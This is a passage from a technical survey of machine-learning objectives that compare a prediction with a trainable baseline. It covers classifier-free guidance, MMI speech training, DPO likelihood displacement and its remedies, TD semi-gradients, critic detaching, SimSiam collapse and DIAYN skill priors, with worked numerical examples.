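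### Training the baseline on real text

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, also need a prediction with extra information and one without. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, get both from one network. In each training step, the program replaces the condition c, such as the label "malamute", with an empty one with a fixed probability, then trains the network to predict the noise as usual. This is condition dropout. To generate an image, the program combines the predictions as

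(1 + w) · prediction with c − w · prediction without c.

A positive guidance weight w exaggerates the difference the label c makes, so the images match the label better but vary less. Ho and Salimans could have trained two networks, but they used a single network because it is simpler and adds no parameters.

*A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) explains why the unconditional prediction is correct. Whether c is dropped does not depend on the image, so the examples without c are a representative sample of all images, and a large enough network that trains successfully learns their true distribution. *Scene Graph Conditioning in Latent Diffusion* (2023) gives 10 percent as the usual rate for dropping c, and *Simplex Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that works on token probabilities.

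Diffusion training never pushes the unconditional prediction down, so a little unconditional training is enough to maintain it. Under a log-ratio objective, the added training of the baseline has to outweigh the objective's downward push on it. We call this added training an anchor and its weight λ.

Suppose the log-ratio term sees only letters that open with "Dear", while the anchor sees all letters, a fraction f of which open that way. If q is the baseline probability of "Dear", the total push on its logit is

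−(1 − q) + λ(f − q).

The baseline settles where this is zero, at q = (λf − 1)/(λ − 1), but only if the weight λ is greater than 1/f. With f = 0.25, the baseline keeps falling unless λ is greater than 4.

| Anchor weight λ | Baseline settles at |
|---|---|
| 4 or less | 0 |
| 5 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.143 |
| 20 | 0.211 |
| 100 | 0.242 |

The true value is 0.25, so even an anchor with a large weight leaves the baseline too low. For a text that makes up a millionth of the data, the weight would have to exceed a million. An anchor on general text therefore can't protect the baseline for specific long responses.

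An anchor on the same texts as the log-ratio is much more efficient. The objective becomes

log p(y|x,c) − (1 − λ) log p(y|x).

At λ = 1 the baseline terms cancel, and the direct gradient is the same as with a stop-gradient and plain subtraction. A larger λ trains both predictions by maximum likelihood. A smaller λ rewards the gap but still pushes the baseline down. When both predictions share weights, the conditioned term helps hold the baseline up, so a smaller λ can be enough at first. In the two-weight model, λ = 1/3 keeps the shared weight b steady on the first step. After that step, λ must be about 0.50 to keep b steady, and the required value approaches 1 as the conditioned prediction nears certainty.

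The same arithmetic applies to a dropout rate. If a program trains the baseline on a share p of the examples and applies the log-ratio to the rest, then λ = p/(1 − p). The usual dropout rate of 10 percent gives λ ≈ 0.11, and λ = 1 requires a rate of 50 percent.

Wang and colleagues put an entropy penalty on masked-image predictions, which is an anchor of this kind if gradients reach it. Some preference-training methods anchor the preferred answer.

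### Penalising distance from the starting model

A drift penalty protects the baseline only if it covers predictions made without c. The penalty that Fränken and colleagues tried compares predictions made with a constitution in the prompt. It covers SAMI's tied baseline, which consists of such predictions, but would not directly protect a separate baseline.

The direction of the divergence also matters. If the starting model gives "Dear" a probability of f, a penalty of β times the divergence from the starting model to the trained one pushes the baseline's logit by an extra β(f − q). This works like the anchor, with the starting model's predictions in place of real data, so β must also exceed 1/f.

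Reinforcement learning normally uses the opposite direction, which averages over the trained model's outputs. The push is then

β · q(1 − q) · [logit(f) − logit(q)], where logit(q) = ln(q/(1 − q)).

The factor q makes this push vanish as the baseline approaches zero. Once the model rarely samples "Dear", its absence barely affects the penalty. With f = 0.25, dropping "Dear" entirely adds only −ln 0.75 = 0.288 nats, multiplied by β, to the penalty, while the log-ratio can increase without limit.

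A penalty can still hold the baseline near its start if β is at least about 9.1. At β = 10, the baseline falls from 0.25 and settles at 0.14, but if a large step takes it below 0.06, it keeps falling. With the first direction at β = 10, the baseline settles at 0.167 from any starting point. When the penalty has the usual direction, small gradient steps therefore help keep the baseline above 0.06, in addition to improving accuracy.

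### When the gradient through the denominator is the purpose

Speech recognition has long trained on a log-ratio without a stop-gradient. The method is called maximum mutual information (MMI) training. For a recording a with correct transcript w, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) writes the objective as

log [ P(w) P(a|w) / Σ_w′ P(w′) P(a|w′) ].

The denominator sums over all possible transcripts, so it is a tied baseline for the probability of the audio. *Comparison of Lattice-Free and Lattice-Based Sequence Discriminative Training Criteria for LVCSR* (2019) defines the objective as the log-probability of the correct transcript given the audio. If P(w) comes from a fixed language model, this differs from the log-ratio log P(a|w) − log P(a) only by the constant log P(w). The objective's maximum is zero, so the log-ratio can't exceed −log P(w).

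A recogniser chooses the transcript with the best score, so the scores of the wrong transcripts matter as much as the score of the right one. In this invented example, the speaker said "ice cream" and the two candidate transcripts are equally likely beforehand.

| | P(audio\|"ice cream") | P(audio\|"I scream") | Probability of "ice cream" given the audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.002 | 0.003 | 40% |
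| Both double | 0.004 | 0.006 | 40% |
| Competitor falls | 0.002 | 0.001 | 67% |

The correct and incorrect transcripts share most of their sounds, so training only on the correct one tends to raise the likelihood of both, and the recogniser still outputs the wrong one. A stop-gradient on the denominator would leave only that kind of training. *Continual learning using lattice-free MMI for speech recognition* (2021) describes the denominator term as minimising the likelihood of all the other paths. This may lower the total probability of the audio, which is harmless because nobody uses the recogniser to generate or predict audio.

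The sum over transcripts has too many terms to compute one by one. Older systems approximate it with a lattice, a compact graph of likely competitors for each recording. Lattice-free systems use one graph of possible sound sequences for all recordings and add up its paths by dynamic programming. The 2016 system trained first on ordinary cross-entropy, then on MMI. In *A Treatise On FST Lattice Based MMI Training* (2022), Haider, Ng and colleagues call MMI one of the two standard methods for training recognisers on whole sequences. Their improved handling of the competitor graph cut word errors by 2.3 to 4.6 percent relative to the standard lattice method, so how a system builds the denominator affects its accuracy. In *A Comparison of Lattice-free Discriminative Training Criteria* (2018), a boosted variant of the objective reduced errors by about 5 percent relative to plain lattice-free MMI.

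A badly weighted denominator can also cause errors. *Lattice-Free Sequence Discriminative Training for Phoneme-Based Neural Transducers* (2022) reports that long sequences add little to the denominator because the language model gives them little weight. Training can then shrink the denominator by moving probability to long sequences, so the model tends to assign them too much.

### Comparison with a stop-gradient

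| Remedy | Direct push on the baseline | Reward for a wider gap | Passes that need gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient, plain subtraction | none | none | one |
| Tied baseline | fades as the alternatives separate | up to log K | K |
| Anchor on the same texts | zero at weight 1, upward above it | only below weight 1 | two |
| Distance penalty | balanced near the start if strong enough | yes, until the balance | two, plus passes through a fixed copy |

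A stop-gradient is the simplest remedy and has no weight to tune, but with plain subtraction it removes the reward for using c. A tied baseline keeps that reward. It suits tasks in which the model must tell alternatives apart, such as recognising speech or following one of several constitutions, provided that a response to one alternative really should be less likely under the others. It also requires a separate way to keep the text fluent, such as stopping training after a few steps, as in SAMI.

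Only the anchor directly trains the model's prediction without c, which matters if people will also use the model that way. It can be combined with either of the other methods. With a stop-gradient or a tied baseline, no term directly pushes down the separate prediction without c, so condition dropout only has to offset forgetting and side effects through shared weights. A dropout rate near the usual 10 percent may then be enough, though the right value depends on how much the model forgets.

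## Preference training that lowers the probability of the preferred answer

Developers also use a difference of log-probabilities to teach language models human preferences. They take the log-probability of an answer that people preferred and subtract that of an answer people rejected for the same prompt. This difference can also grow while the model gets worse, and the preferred answer often becomes less probable.

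### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has two stages. Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to get a high reward while staying close to a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) merged the two stages into a single loss, called DPO.

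1. The model that best trades off reward r against drift, with weight β on the drift, is π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.
2. Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).
3. Under the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, people prefer answer y_w to answer y_l with probability σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)). Z(x) is the same for both answers and cancels.
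4. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, −log σ(βM), where the margin M is

[log π(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)] − [log π(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)].

Each bracket is the change in an answer's log-probability since the reference model. The reference has fixed weights, so its terms drop out of the derivative. The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u), so the gradient of the loss is

−β · σ(−βM) · [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)].

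A training step pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down with equal strength. But the loss depends only on the margin M, so it falls whenever M grows, even if both answers become less probable.

### How a step can lower both answers

The two pushes act on the same weights. If g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, a small step along g_w − g_l changes the preferred answer's log-probability in proportion to

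‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l.

The first term is the increase in the preferred answer's probability from training directly on that answer. The second is the decrease caused by lowering the rejected answer's probability, and it is larger when the two answers' gradients are similar. If the second term exceeds the first, the preferred answer becomes less likely.

Suppose a model can reply "No", "Never" or "Yes", and people prefer "No" to "Never". Each word has a fixed position on a scale from negative to positive, with "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. A word's logit is its position times a trainable number h, plus a constant. The derivative of the margin M between "No" and "Never" with respect to h is therefore −1 − (−2) = 1. With β = 1, the factor σ(−βM) starts at 0.5, so one gradient step of size 2 raises h by 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.

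| Word | Position | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (preferred) | −1 | 0.600 | 0.279 |
| "Never" (rejected) | −2 | 0.200 | 0.034 |
| "Yes" | +1 | 0.200 | 0.687 |

The margin rises from 0 to 1 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313, but the model ends up mostly giving the opposite of the preferred answer. At the start, the gradients for the preferred and rejected answers are g_w = −0.2 and g_l = −1.2. Pushing down the rejected answer also pushes down the preferred one, and this side effect (g_w·g_l = 0.24) is six times as large as the preferred answer's own upward push (g_w² = 0.04).

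In DPO, the damage is that the preferred answer and other good answers lose probability. Making the rejected answer less probable is partly the aim. A stop-gradient on the rejected answer would leave only weighted fine-tuning on preferred answers, and the model would learn nothing directly from the rejected ones. Baseline degradation differs because both terms score the same text, one with the condition and one without it, and nobody wants the prediction without the condition to get worse.

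### Why the reference stays fixed

If the reference model had trainable weights of its own, the loss could fall without any improvement in the trained model, because the reference could become less likely to give preferred answers and more likely to give rejected ones.

Using the current weights as the reference, behind a stop-gradient, causes a different problem because the pushes never weaken. Both changes since the reference are always zero, so M stays at zero and the factor σ(−βM) stays at 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of their method without this factor can make the model degenerate. With a frozen copy as the reference, the factor shrinks as the margin M grows.

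KTO scores each answer, desirable or undesirable, against its reference point z₀ instead of a second answer. To estimate z₀, Ethayarajh and colleagues pair each prompt in a small batch with the answer to another prompt, average the changes in log-probability over these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. If a model makes all kinds of answers more probable, z₀ also rises, so the model gains little.

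Ethayarajh and colleagues block the gradient through z₀ to make training more stable. Without the block, training on a desirable answer would also lower z₀ by making the mismatched answers less probable, which is a form of baseline degradation. Training on an undesirable answer would raise z₀. The floor at zero would limit the first effect, because no gradient flows once the average over mismatched answers is negative. Blocking the gradient does not prevent every decline, and they warn that too high a learning rate makes both desirable and undesirable answers less probable.

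### Likelihood displacement

Several groups noticed in 2024 that DPO often lowers the probability of preferred answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this effect "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Others had attributed the effect to limited model capacity, long answers, large datasets or earlier fine-tuning. To test these explanations, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt asking whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

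| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained, apart from variants of the preferred one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | none notable |

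The shift in the last row is harmless because the probability moved to variants of "yes" with different capitalization or spacing. Displacement also occurred in models without the earlier fine-tuning, so none of the four explanations is necessary for it.

Razin and colleagues then used DPO to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers per request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it counted as the preferred one. Otherwise, another model chose between them. Training lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama, and by similar amounts on held-out test requests. Refusing was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

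The models already refused most requests, so both answers were refusals for more than 70 percent of the prompts. Training then lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another, much as it lowered that of "Never" to favour "No".

From an analysis of how training changes a model's internal representations, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. They add up the representations at each position of an answer, giving H_w for the preferred answer and H_l for the rejected one. The score is

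H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖².

This score has the same form as the condition on the gradients, with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts that the preferred answer will become less probable. The researchers sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, by this score and trained on groups of 512. In every model tested, the probability of the preferred answers fell more in groups with higher scores. In groups with low scores, it rose. An earlier measure, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict the decline.

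### How common and how harmful it is

How much DPO lowers the probability of preferred answers varies greatly between models and datasets. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) ran DPO on four models and two datasets. On Anthropic-HH, a dataset of dialogues, the average log-probability of preferred answers fell by 11.90 nats for a model with 410 million weights, by 6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B, and by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, it rose by 1.13 nats for LLaMA-7B. Model size alone does not explain these differences, since Qwen1.5-7B and LLaMA-7B both have about 7 billion weights but had very different results on Anthropic-HH.

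*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some decline. It proves that the DPO loss is the same whether the drift penalty behind it covers every possible answer or only those in the dataset. With the narrower penalty, the best solution gives each answer in the dataset at most 1/e, or 37 percent, of its original probability, provided that some answer outside the dataset would earn at least as high a reward. That condition is easy to meet because a dataset usually holds only two answers per prompt. Minimizing the DPO loss therefore does not determine whether the model stays close to its reference or moves probability to answers nobody has rated.

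A decline in the preferred answer's probability does not necessarily make the model worse. Because DPO often improves general instruction following, Razin and colleagues infer that the decline may often be harmless there. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compared the probability of preferred answers with how often a judge favoured the model's output. It found that raising that probability did not consistently improve the output, and that the best models were not those that gave preferred answers the highest probability.

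When *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) used DPO to teach models new words, the preferred and rejected answers both became less probable, and the generated text degenerated. Adding a reward for raising the preferred answer's probability above its starting value made training much more stable.

### Holding up the preferred answer

The simplest remedy adds ordinary maximum-likelihood training on the preferred answer, with a weight α. The strength of the upward push becomes β · σ(−βM) + α. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that with the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the added term is at least ten times as strong as DPO's own push. The added term also stays constant while DPO's push fades, so training increasingly resembles plain fine-tuning on the preferred answers. With a much smaller α, though, the preferred answer's probability falls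 again.

DPO-Positive acts only when the preferred answer falls below its reference probability. It subtracts a penalty inside the sigmoid:

λ · max(0, log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π(y_w|x)).

While the penalty is active, the push on the preferred answer is 1 + λ times as strong as the push on the rejected one. In the "No" and "Never" example, the combined push on h just below the reference level is 1 − 0.2λ, so λ must exceed 5 to stop the decline. According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), the original DPO-Positive experiments used values of λ from 5 to 500. Cho and colleagues object that the rejected answer still dominates the loss, because its log-probability can fall without limit.

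*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studied DPO with an added likelihood term. The term largely kept the probability of preferred answers from falling, but the models still got worse at tasks outside the training target.

### Choosing different pairs

In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. Most of these paired a refusal with an answer that complied. Training on them raised the refusal rate above its starting level. Adding a likelihood term and training on the full dataset also prevented the drop in refusals, but raised the rate less. The filter has to discard most of the pairs, because refusals fell again when it kept more than 15 percent of them.

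The advantage did not carry over to general chat. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared remedies on Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback. The table shows the percentage of AlpacaEval 2 prompts on which a judge preferred the model's answer to that of a strong reference system. The first column corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Training | Corrected win rate | Raw win rate |
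|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.73 | 10.19 |
| DPO | 9.37 | 16.77 |
| DPO with added likelihood term | 4.25 | 8.45 |
| DPO-Positive | 4.53 | 4.04 |
| DPO on 50 percent of pairs, filtered by Razin's score | 6.16 | 11.93 |
| DPO on 90 percent of pairs, filtered by Razin's score | 8.13 | 13.91 |
| MixDPO | 14.42 | 36.65 |

All four established remedies scored below plain DPO. The comparison does not include the probabilities of the preferred answers, so the remedies may have kept those probabilities from falling without improving the output, or they may have needed different settings.

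MixDPO, Pang and colleagues' method, uses DPO only on pairs whose answers received clearly different quality ratings. For the 7,387 pairs with close ratings, it trains on the preferred answer alone. But its lead is fragile. When Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next tenth, the corrected win rate fell to 8.72, below plain DPO's. On six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the original MixDPO averaged 62.8 percent and DPO 62.1.

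### Weakening the push on the rejected answer

Other methods leave the preferred answer alone and limit the downward push. Cho and colleagues' Bounded-DPO replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture,

λ · π(y_l|x) + (1 − λ) · π_ref(y_l|x).

The reference part of the mixture cannot fall, which puts a lower limit on the mixture, so lowering the rejected answer's probability can increase the margin only by a limited amount. For a single pair, and as long as every step lowers the loss, the preferred answer provably keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its original probability. With λ = 0.5, it can lose at most half.

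Mouiche and Bahi multiply the rejected answer's term by a gate between 0 and 1, computed from the geometric mean of that answer's token probabilities. With their default settings, the gate is 0.99 when the mean is 0.2, 0.5 when it is 0.1, and 0.08 when it is 0.05. The gate needs a stop-gradient because, once the rejected answer has fallen below its reference probability, a larger gate widens the margin, so a gradient through the gate would make the rejected answer more probable.

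The next table shows average changes in log-probability, in nats, for the 410-million-parameter model on Anthropic-HH. IPO trains toward a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, Cal-DPO moves the changes in the answers' log-probabilities toward fixed targets, and DPO-Shift weakens the rejected term equally for all pairs.

| Method | Margin | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
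| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

The methods with the widest margins lowered the probability of preferred and unrelated answers the most. IPO and gated DPO reached the same margin, but only gated DPO made the preferred answers more likely. It is less certain that this improves the output. Judge models favoured the gated versions in 52.0 to 68.7 percent of comparisons, but the test had only 30 prompts. Cal-DPO also made the preferred answers more likely here, but it scored well below DPO in Pang and colleagues' chat test.

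Some methods work on individual tokens, because a rejected answer usually contains much that is correct. *SLIME* (2026) penalises the model when a token in the rejected answer becomes extremely improbable. *GAW-PO* (2026) targets the overlap g_w · g_l directly. It compares each rejected token's gradient with the gradient of the preferred answer, and weakens the update against that token when lowering its probability would also lower the preferred answer's.

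### A push that fades as the answer becomes rare

DPO's own factor, σ(−βM), weakens the downward push only slowly as the margin M grows. With β = 0.1, a margin of 20 nats still leaves about a quarter of the original strength. With β = 0.01, which Pang and colleagues used, the same margin leaves 90 percent.

The problem is more severe in policy-gradient training on stored answers. Suppose an earlier version of the model, μ, wrote answers to mathematics problems, and each correct answer earns a reward of +1 and each wrong one −1. The simplest update follows the gradient of reward × log π, where π is the current model's probability of the answer. For a wrong answer, this objective is −log π, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training on fresh samples mostly avoids the problem because the model rarely writes an answer that has become improbable, but a stored wrong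 answer stays in the dataset, and training keeps lowering its probability.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, known as TOPR, weight each wrong answer by its current probability divided by its original one, with a maximum of 1:

```
ratio = exp(logp - logp_old)
w     = where(reward < 0, minimum(ratio, 1), 1)
loss  = -(w.detach() * reward * logp)
```

For a wrong answer that has become less probable, the weighted gradient is (π/μ) · ∇ log π, which equals ∇π/μ because ∇ log π = ∇π/π. Training therefore lowers the probability itself rather than its logarithm, and a probability cannot fall below zero. Le Roux and colleagues prove that this objective has an upper limit, and that any fixed positive minimum weight on wrong answers would remove that limit.

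Without the stop-gradient, the sign problem would recur in the weight instead of the reward. The derivative of ratio × log π with respect to log π would be ratio × (log π + 1), which is negative when log π is below −1, so training would make wrong answers in that range more probable.

The table compares how strongly training pushes down an unwanted answer as that answer becomes rarer. The values in each column are relative to that column's starting value. In the two DPO columns, the preferred answer keeps its original probability.

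| Probability relative to the start | Plain log π | DPO, β = 0.1 | Bounded-DPO, β = 0.1, λ = 0.5 | TOPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.019 | 0.01 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.000002 | 0.000001 |

The ratio is computed over the whole answer, so the push on a long answer weakens early. If each of 500 tokens becomes 1 percent less probable, the ratio is already 0.0066.

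In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (TOPR), Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 16 stored solutions to each GSM8K mathematics problem, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The plain update improved accuracy at first, but accuracy then collapsed, and by the end most of the model's outputs were degenerate. DPO remained stable but performed much worse than TOPR. Training without the wrong answers was also stable, but accuracy was substantially lower than with them, so lowering the probability of wrong answers is worth keeping in a limited form.

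Removing the ratio's maximum of 1 and applying the ratio to correct answers too did not affect accuracy under default settings. It did affect accuracy when 60 percent of the answers were wrong and the limit on gradient size was much looser. Faulty reasoning then rose from 12 percent of outputs in the starting model to 31 percent, while TOPR still improved on the starting model.

Subtracting a constant baseline from every reward to reduce variance leaves the expected update unchanged only when the samples come from the current model. With stored answers and rewards of ±1, subtracting c gives correct answers a weight of 1 − c and wrong ones 1 + c, which has the same effect as changing their proportions in the dataset. Accuracy was highest when correct answers had about 10 to 20 percent of the total weight. If half the stored answers are correct, c = 0.7 gives the correct ones 15 percent of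 the total weight.

With so few correct answers, training tends to lower the probability of almost every answer in the dataset, including the correct ones. TOPR recovers because a correct answer keeps its full weight of 1 however improbable it has become. When Le Roux and colleagues applied the truncated ratio to correct answers too, the weight of those answers shrank along with their probability, and the model could not recover.

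## The same fault in critics, learned targets and learned priors

Other training objectives also compare a prediction with a reference that the same training can change. The reference may be a later value estimate, the network's output for a second view of an image, a prior over skills, or the prediction of a better-informed copy of the model. Most of these objectives are meant to close the gap between the two, so the reference usually fails by moving toward the prediction rather than away from it.

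### Value targets

In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onward. Temporal-difference (TD) learning trains a network v to estimate values from single steps. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the target for v(s) is r + γv(s′), where γ discounts later rewards. The TD error is

δ = r + γ v(s′) − v(s).

The target contains the network's own estimate for the next state, so gradient descent on ½δ² changes the weights by

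α δ [∇v(s) − γ ∇v(s′)].

The first term moves the estimate toward the target, and the second moves the target toward the estimate. Suppose the program stores a separate value for each state, with v(s) = 0 and v(s′) = 1, no reward and no discount. One step with α = 0.5 brings both values to 0.5. The error is now zero, even if 1 was the correct value of s′. A stop-gradient on the target keeps v(s′) at 1. Researchers call the update with the stop-gradient a semi-gradient and the update without it a residual gradient.

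Later steps from s′ can correct the error in a deterministic environment, but not in a stochastic one. Suppose state A leads to B or C with equal probability, and the agent then earns 1 from B or 0 from C. With unlimited data and no discount, the two updates converge to different values.

| State | Correct value | Semi-gradient | Residual gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
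| C | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The average squared error for steps from A is the square of the average error plus the variance of the target. Training can reduce the variance only by making the estimates for B and C more alike. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the resulting bias a major flaw. *Temporal Difference Learning with Continuous Time and State in the Stochastic Setting* (2022) derives a similar extra term for systems that change continuously, and attributes it to the residual gradient being a true gradient method. Removing the bias would require two independent next states from the same starting point. According to *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020), such true gradient methods are feasible only if transitions are deterministic or the agent can reverse them.

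Residual gradients can also fail without randomness. *Reinforcement Learning by Value Gradients* (2008) studies a related method that learns the slope of the value function. It gives an example in which the error has many local minima, only one of which corresponds to the best policy. It compares the method to maximising a function by reducing the square of its slope, which can just as well end at a minimum as at a maximum.

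The argument for residual gradients is that they reliably converge. *Policy Learning for Individualized Treatment Regimes on Infinite Time Horizon* (2023) notes that semi-gradients follow no explicit objective and can diverge with neural networks. Even a model with one weight can diverge if the data leave out some steps. Suppose v(A) = w and v(B) = 2w, with no rewards, so the correct w is zero. Training uses only steps from A to B, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. The target is then 1.8w, which is always further from zero than the estimate, w. Each semi-gradient step multiplies w by 1.08, making it about 2,200 times as large after 100 steps. Each residual-gradient step multiplies w by 0.936, leaving about 0.1 percent of its original value after 100 steps.

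A target network computes the target with an older copy of the weights. If the program replaces the copy every 100 steps, w grows only 1.8-fold between replacements. The target network slows the divergence but does not stop it, and it delays the spread of new information about rewards to earlier states.

Despite these risks, semi-gradients became the usual choice in deep reinforcement learning, where learning with them is often much faster, according to *Dual RL* (2023). Many current methods for language models, including GRPO, need no value network.

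### A critic inside the policy loss

An actor-critic method trains a policy together with a value estimate V, called the critic, which serves as the variance-reduction baseline. The policy loss for a sampled action a with return R is

−log π(a) · (R − V).

If the programmer forgets to detach V, the derivative of the loss with respect to V is log π(a). This is negative, so gradient descent pushes V up, even though V is subtracted. Undetached rewards have the same sign trap. The push equals −log π(a), whatever the reward, and its average over sampled actions is the policy's entropy.

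Suppose a model opens a letter with "Dear" half the time, and gets a reward of 1 for "Dear" and 0 for anything else. The critic's loss, ½(R − V)², pulls V toward the mean reward of 0.5. The stray gradient from the policy loss pushes V up by 0.693 on average, so V settles at 1.193, above the highest possible reward. The score function is 0.5 for "Dear" and −0.5 for other openings, which makes the policy updates −0.097 and 0.597. They still average 0.25, but with a correct critic both would be 0.25. If V is also the target for earlier states, their values become too high as well.

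In code that replaces log π with a probability ratio, which starts at 1, the same mistake pushes V down by about 1 per sample.

In continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints, the actor often learns directly from the critic, by choosing actions to which the critic gives a high score. The critic computes this score, Q(s,a), for action a in state s. If the actor's update can also change the critic's weights, it can raise Q for the actions the actor already chooses. Programmers prevent this by freezing the critic's weights during the update or leaving them out of the actor's optimiser. They don't detach Q, because the actor's gradient has to pass through Q to reach the action.

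### Two views of one image

Some vision models learn without labels by producing similar outputs for two altered copies of an image, such as copies with different crops and colours. A network can satisfy this objective perfectly by giving the same output for every image, which makes the output useless. This failure is called collapse.

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, introduced SimSiam, which avoids collapse with a stop-gradient. One encoder processes both views, and a small second network, the predictor, transforms one of the outputs. The loss is the negative cosine similarity between the predictor's output and the other encoder output, which has a stop-gradient. It reaches its minimum of −1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The views then swap roles.

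Chen and He trained a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet for 100 passes through the data, then tested how well a linear classifier could sort images into 1,000 classes from the frozen network's outputs.

| Variant | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SimSiam | 67.7% |
| Without the stop-gradient | 0.1% |
| Without the predictor | 0.1% |
| Predictor fixed at random weights | 1.5% |
| No batch normalisation in the predictor and the encoder's last layers | 34.6% |

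An accuracy of 0.1 percent is chance level, which training can also reach by diverging. In the run without the stop-gradient, the loss quickly reached −1, its lowest possible value, and the outputs stopped varying between images, so the model had collapsed rather than diverged.

The stop-gradient is not enough without the predictor. Suppose the outputs for two views are the numbers 3 and 1. If each number serves in turn as the other's fixed target, both still move toward the middle, at half the speed they would without the stop-gradient. With the predictor, the two sides are no longer interchangeable.

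Chen and He suggest that SimSiam alternates between choosing a target vector for each image and training the encoder to match those targets while they stay fixed. K-means clustering similarly alternates between assigning points to clusters and moving the cluster centres. Two experiments fit this account. Computing the targets 10 or 100 steps in advance worked slightly better than recomputing them at every step. With a moving average of each image's target, SimSiam could be trained without a predictor and reached 55.0 percent accuracy.

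They add that this does not explain why collapse does not occur. They tentatively suggest that a randomly initialised network already gives different outputs for different images, and that no gradient moves all the targets together toward a constant.

BYOL, an earlier method, computes the target with a moving average of the encoder's weights. Chen and He found that the average isn't needed to prevent collapse but can improve accuracy. After 800 passes through the data, their version of BYOL reached 74.3 percent accuracy and SimSiam reached 71.3 percent.

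Later work found limits to the stop-gradient. In *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (2022), small networks trained on large datasets tended to collapse despite it. Switching to continual learning, where the data arrive in stages, removed the collapse and recovered up to 18 percentage points. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) tested the stop-gradient on a classifier of handwritten digits that also learns a vector for each label. The stop-gradient kept the label vectors from drawing together late in training and left early learning unchanged, but the training loss no longer fell as low.

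### A learned prior over skills

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues developed a method for teaching simulated robots a set of different behaviours without any task reward. In *Diversity is All You Need* (2018), known as DIAYN, the program draws a skill number z from a prior p(z) at the start of each episode, and the policy acts according to that number. A second network, the discriminator q, guesses the skill from the state s that the robot reaches. The reward is

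log q(z|s) − log p(z).

This is a log-ratio in which the state is the extra information and the prior is the baseline. If q is exact, the log-ratio is the pointwise mutual information between skill and state. Training produced skills such as running, hopping and flipping.

Eysenbach and colleagues kept the prior over skills, p(z), uniform because an earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, had learned the prior and ended up using only a few skills. If ℓ(z) is the average of log q(z|s) for skill z, the prior that maximises the average reward is proportional to e^ℓ(z). This prior favours skills that are already easy to recognise, so they get more practice and the others rarely get the chance to improve.

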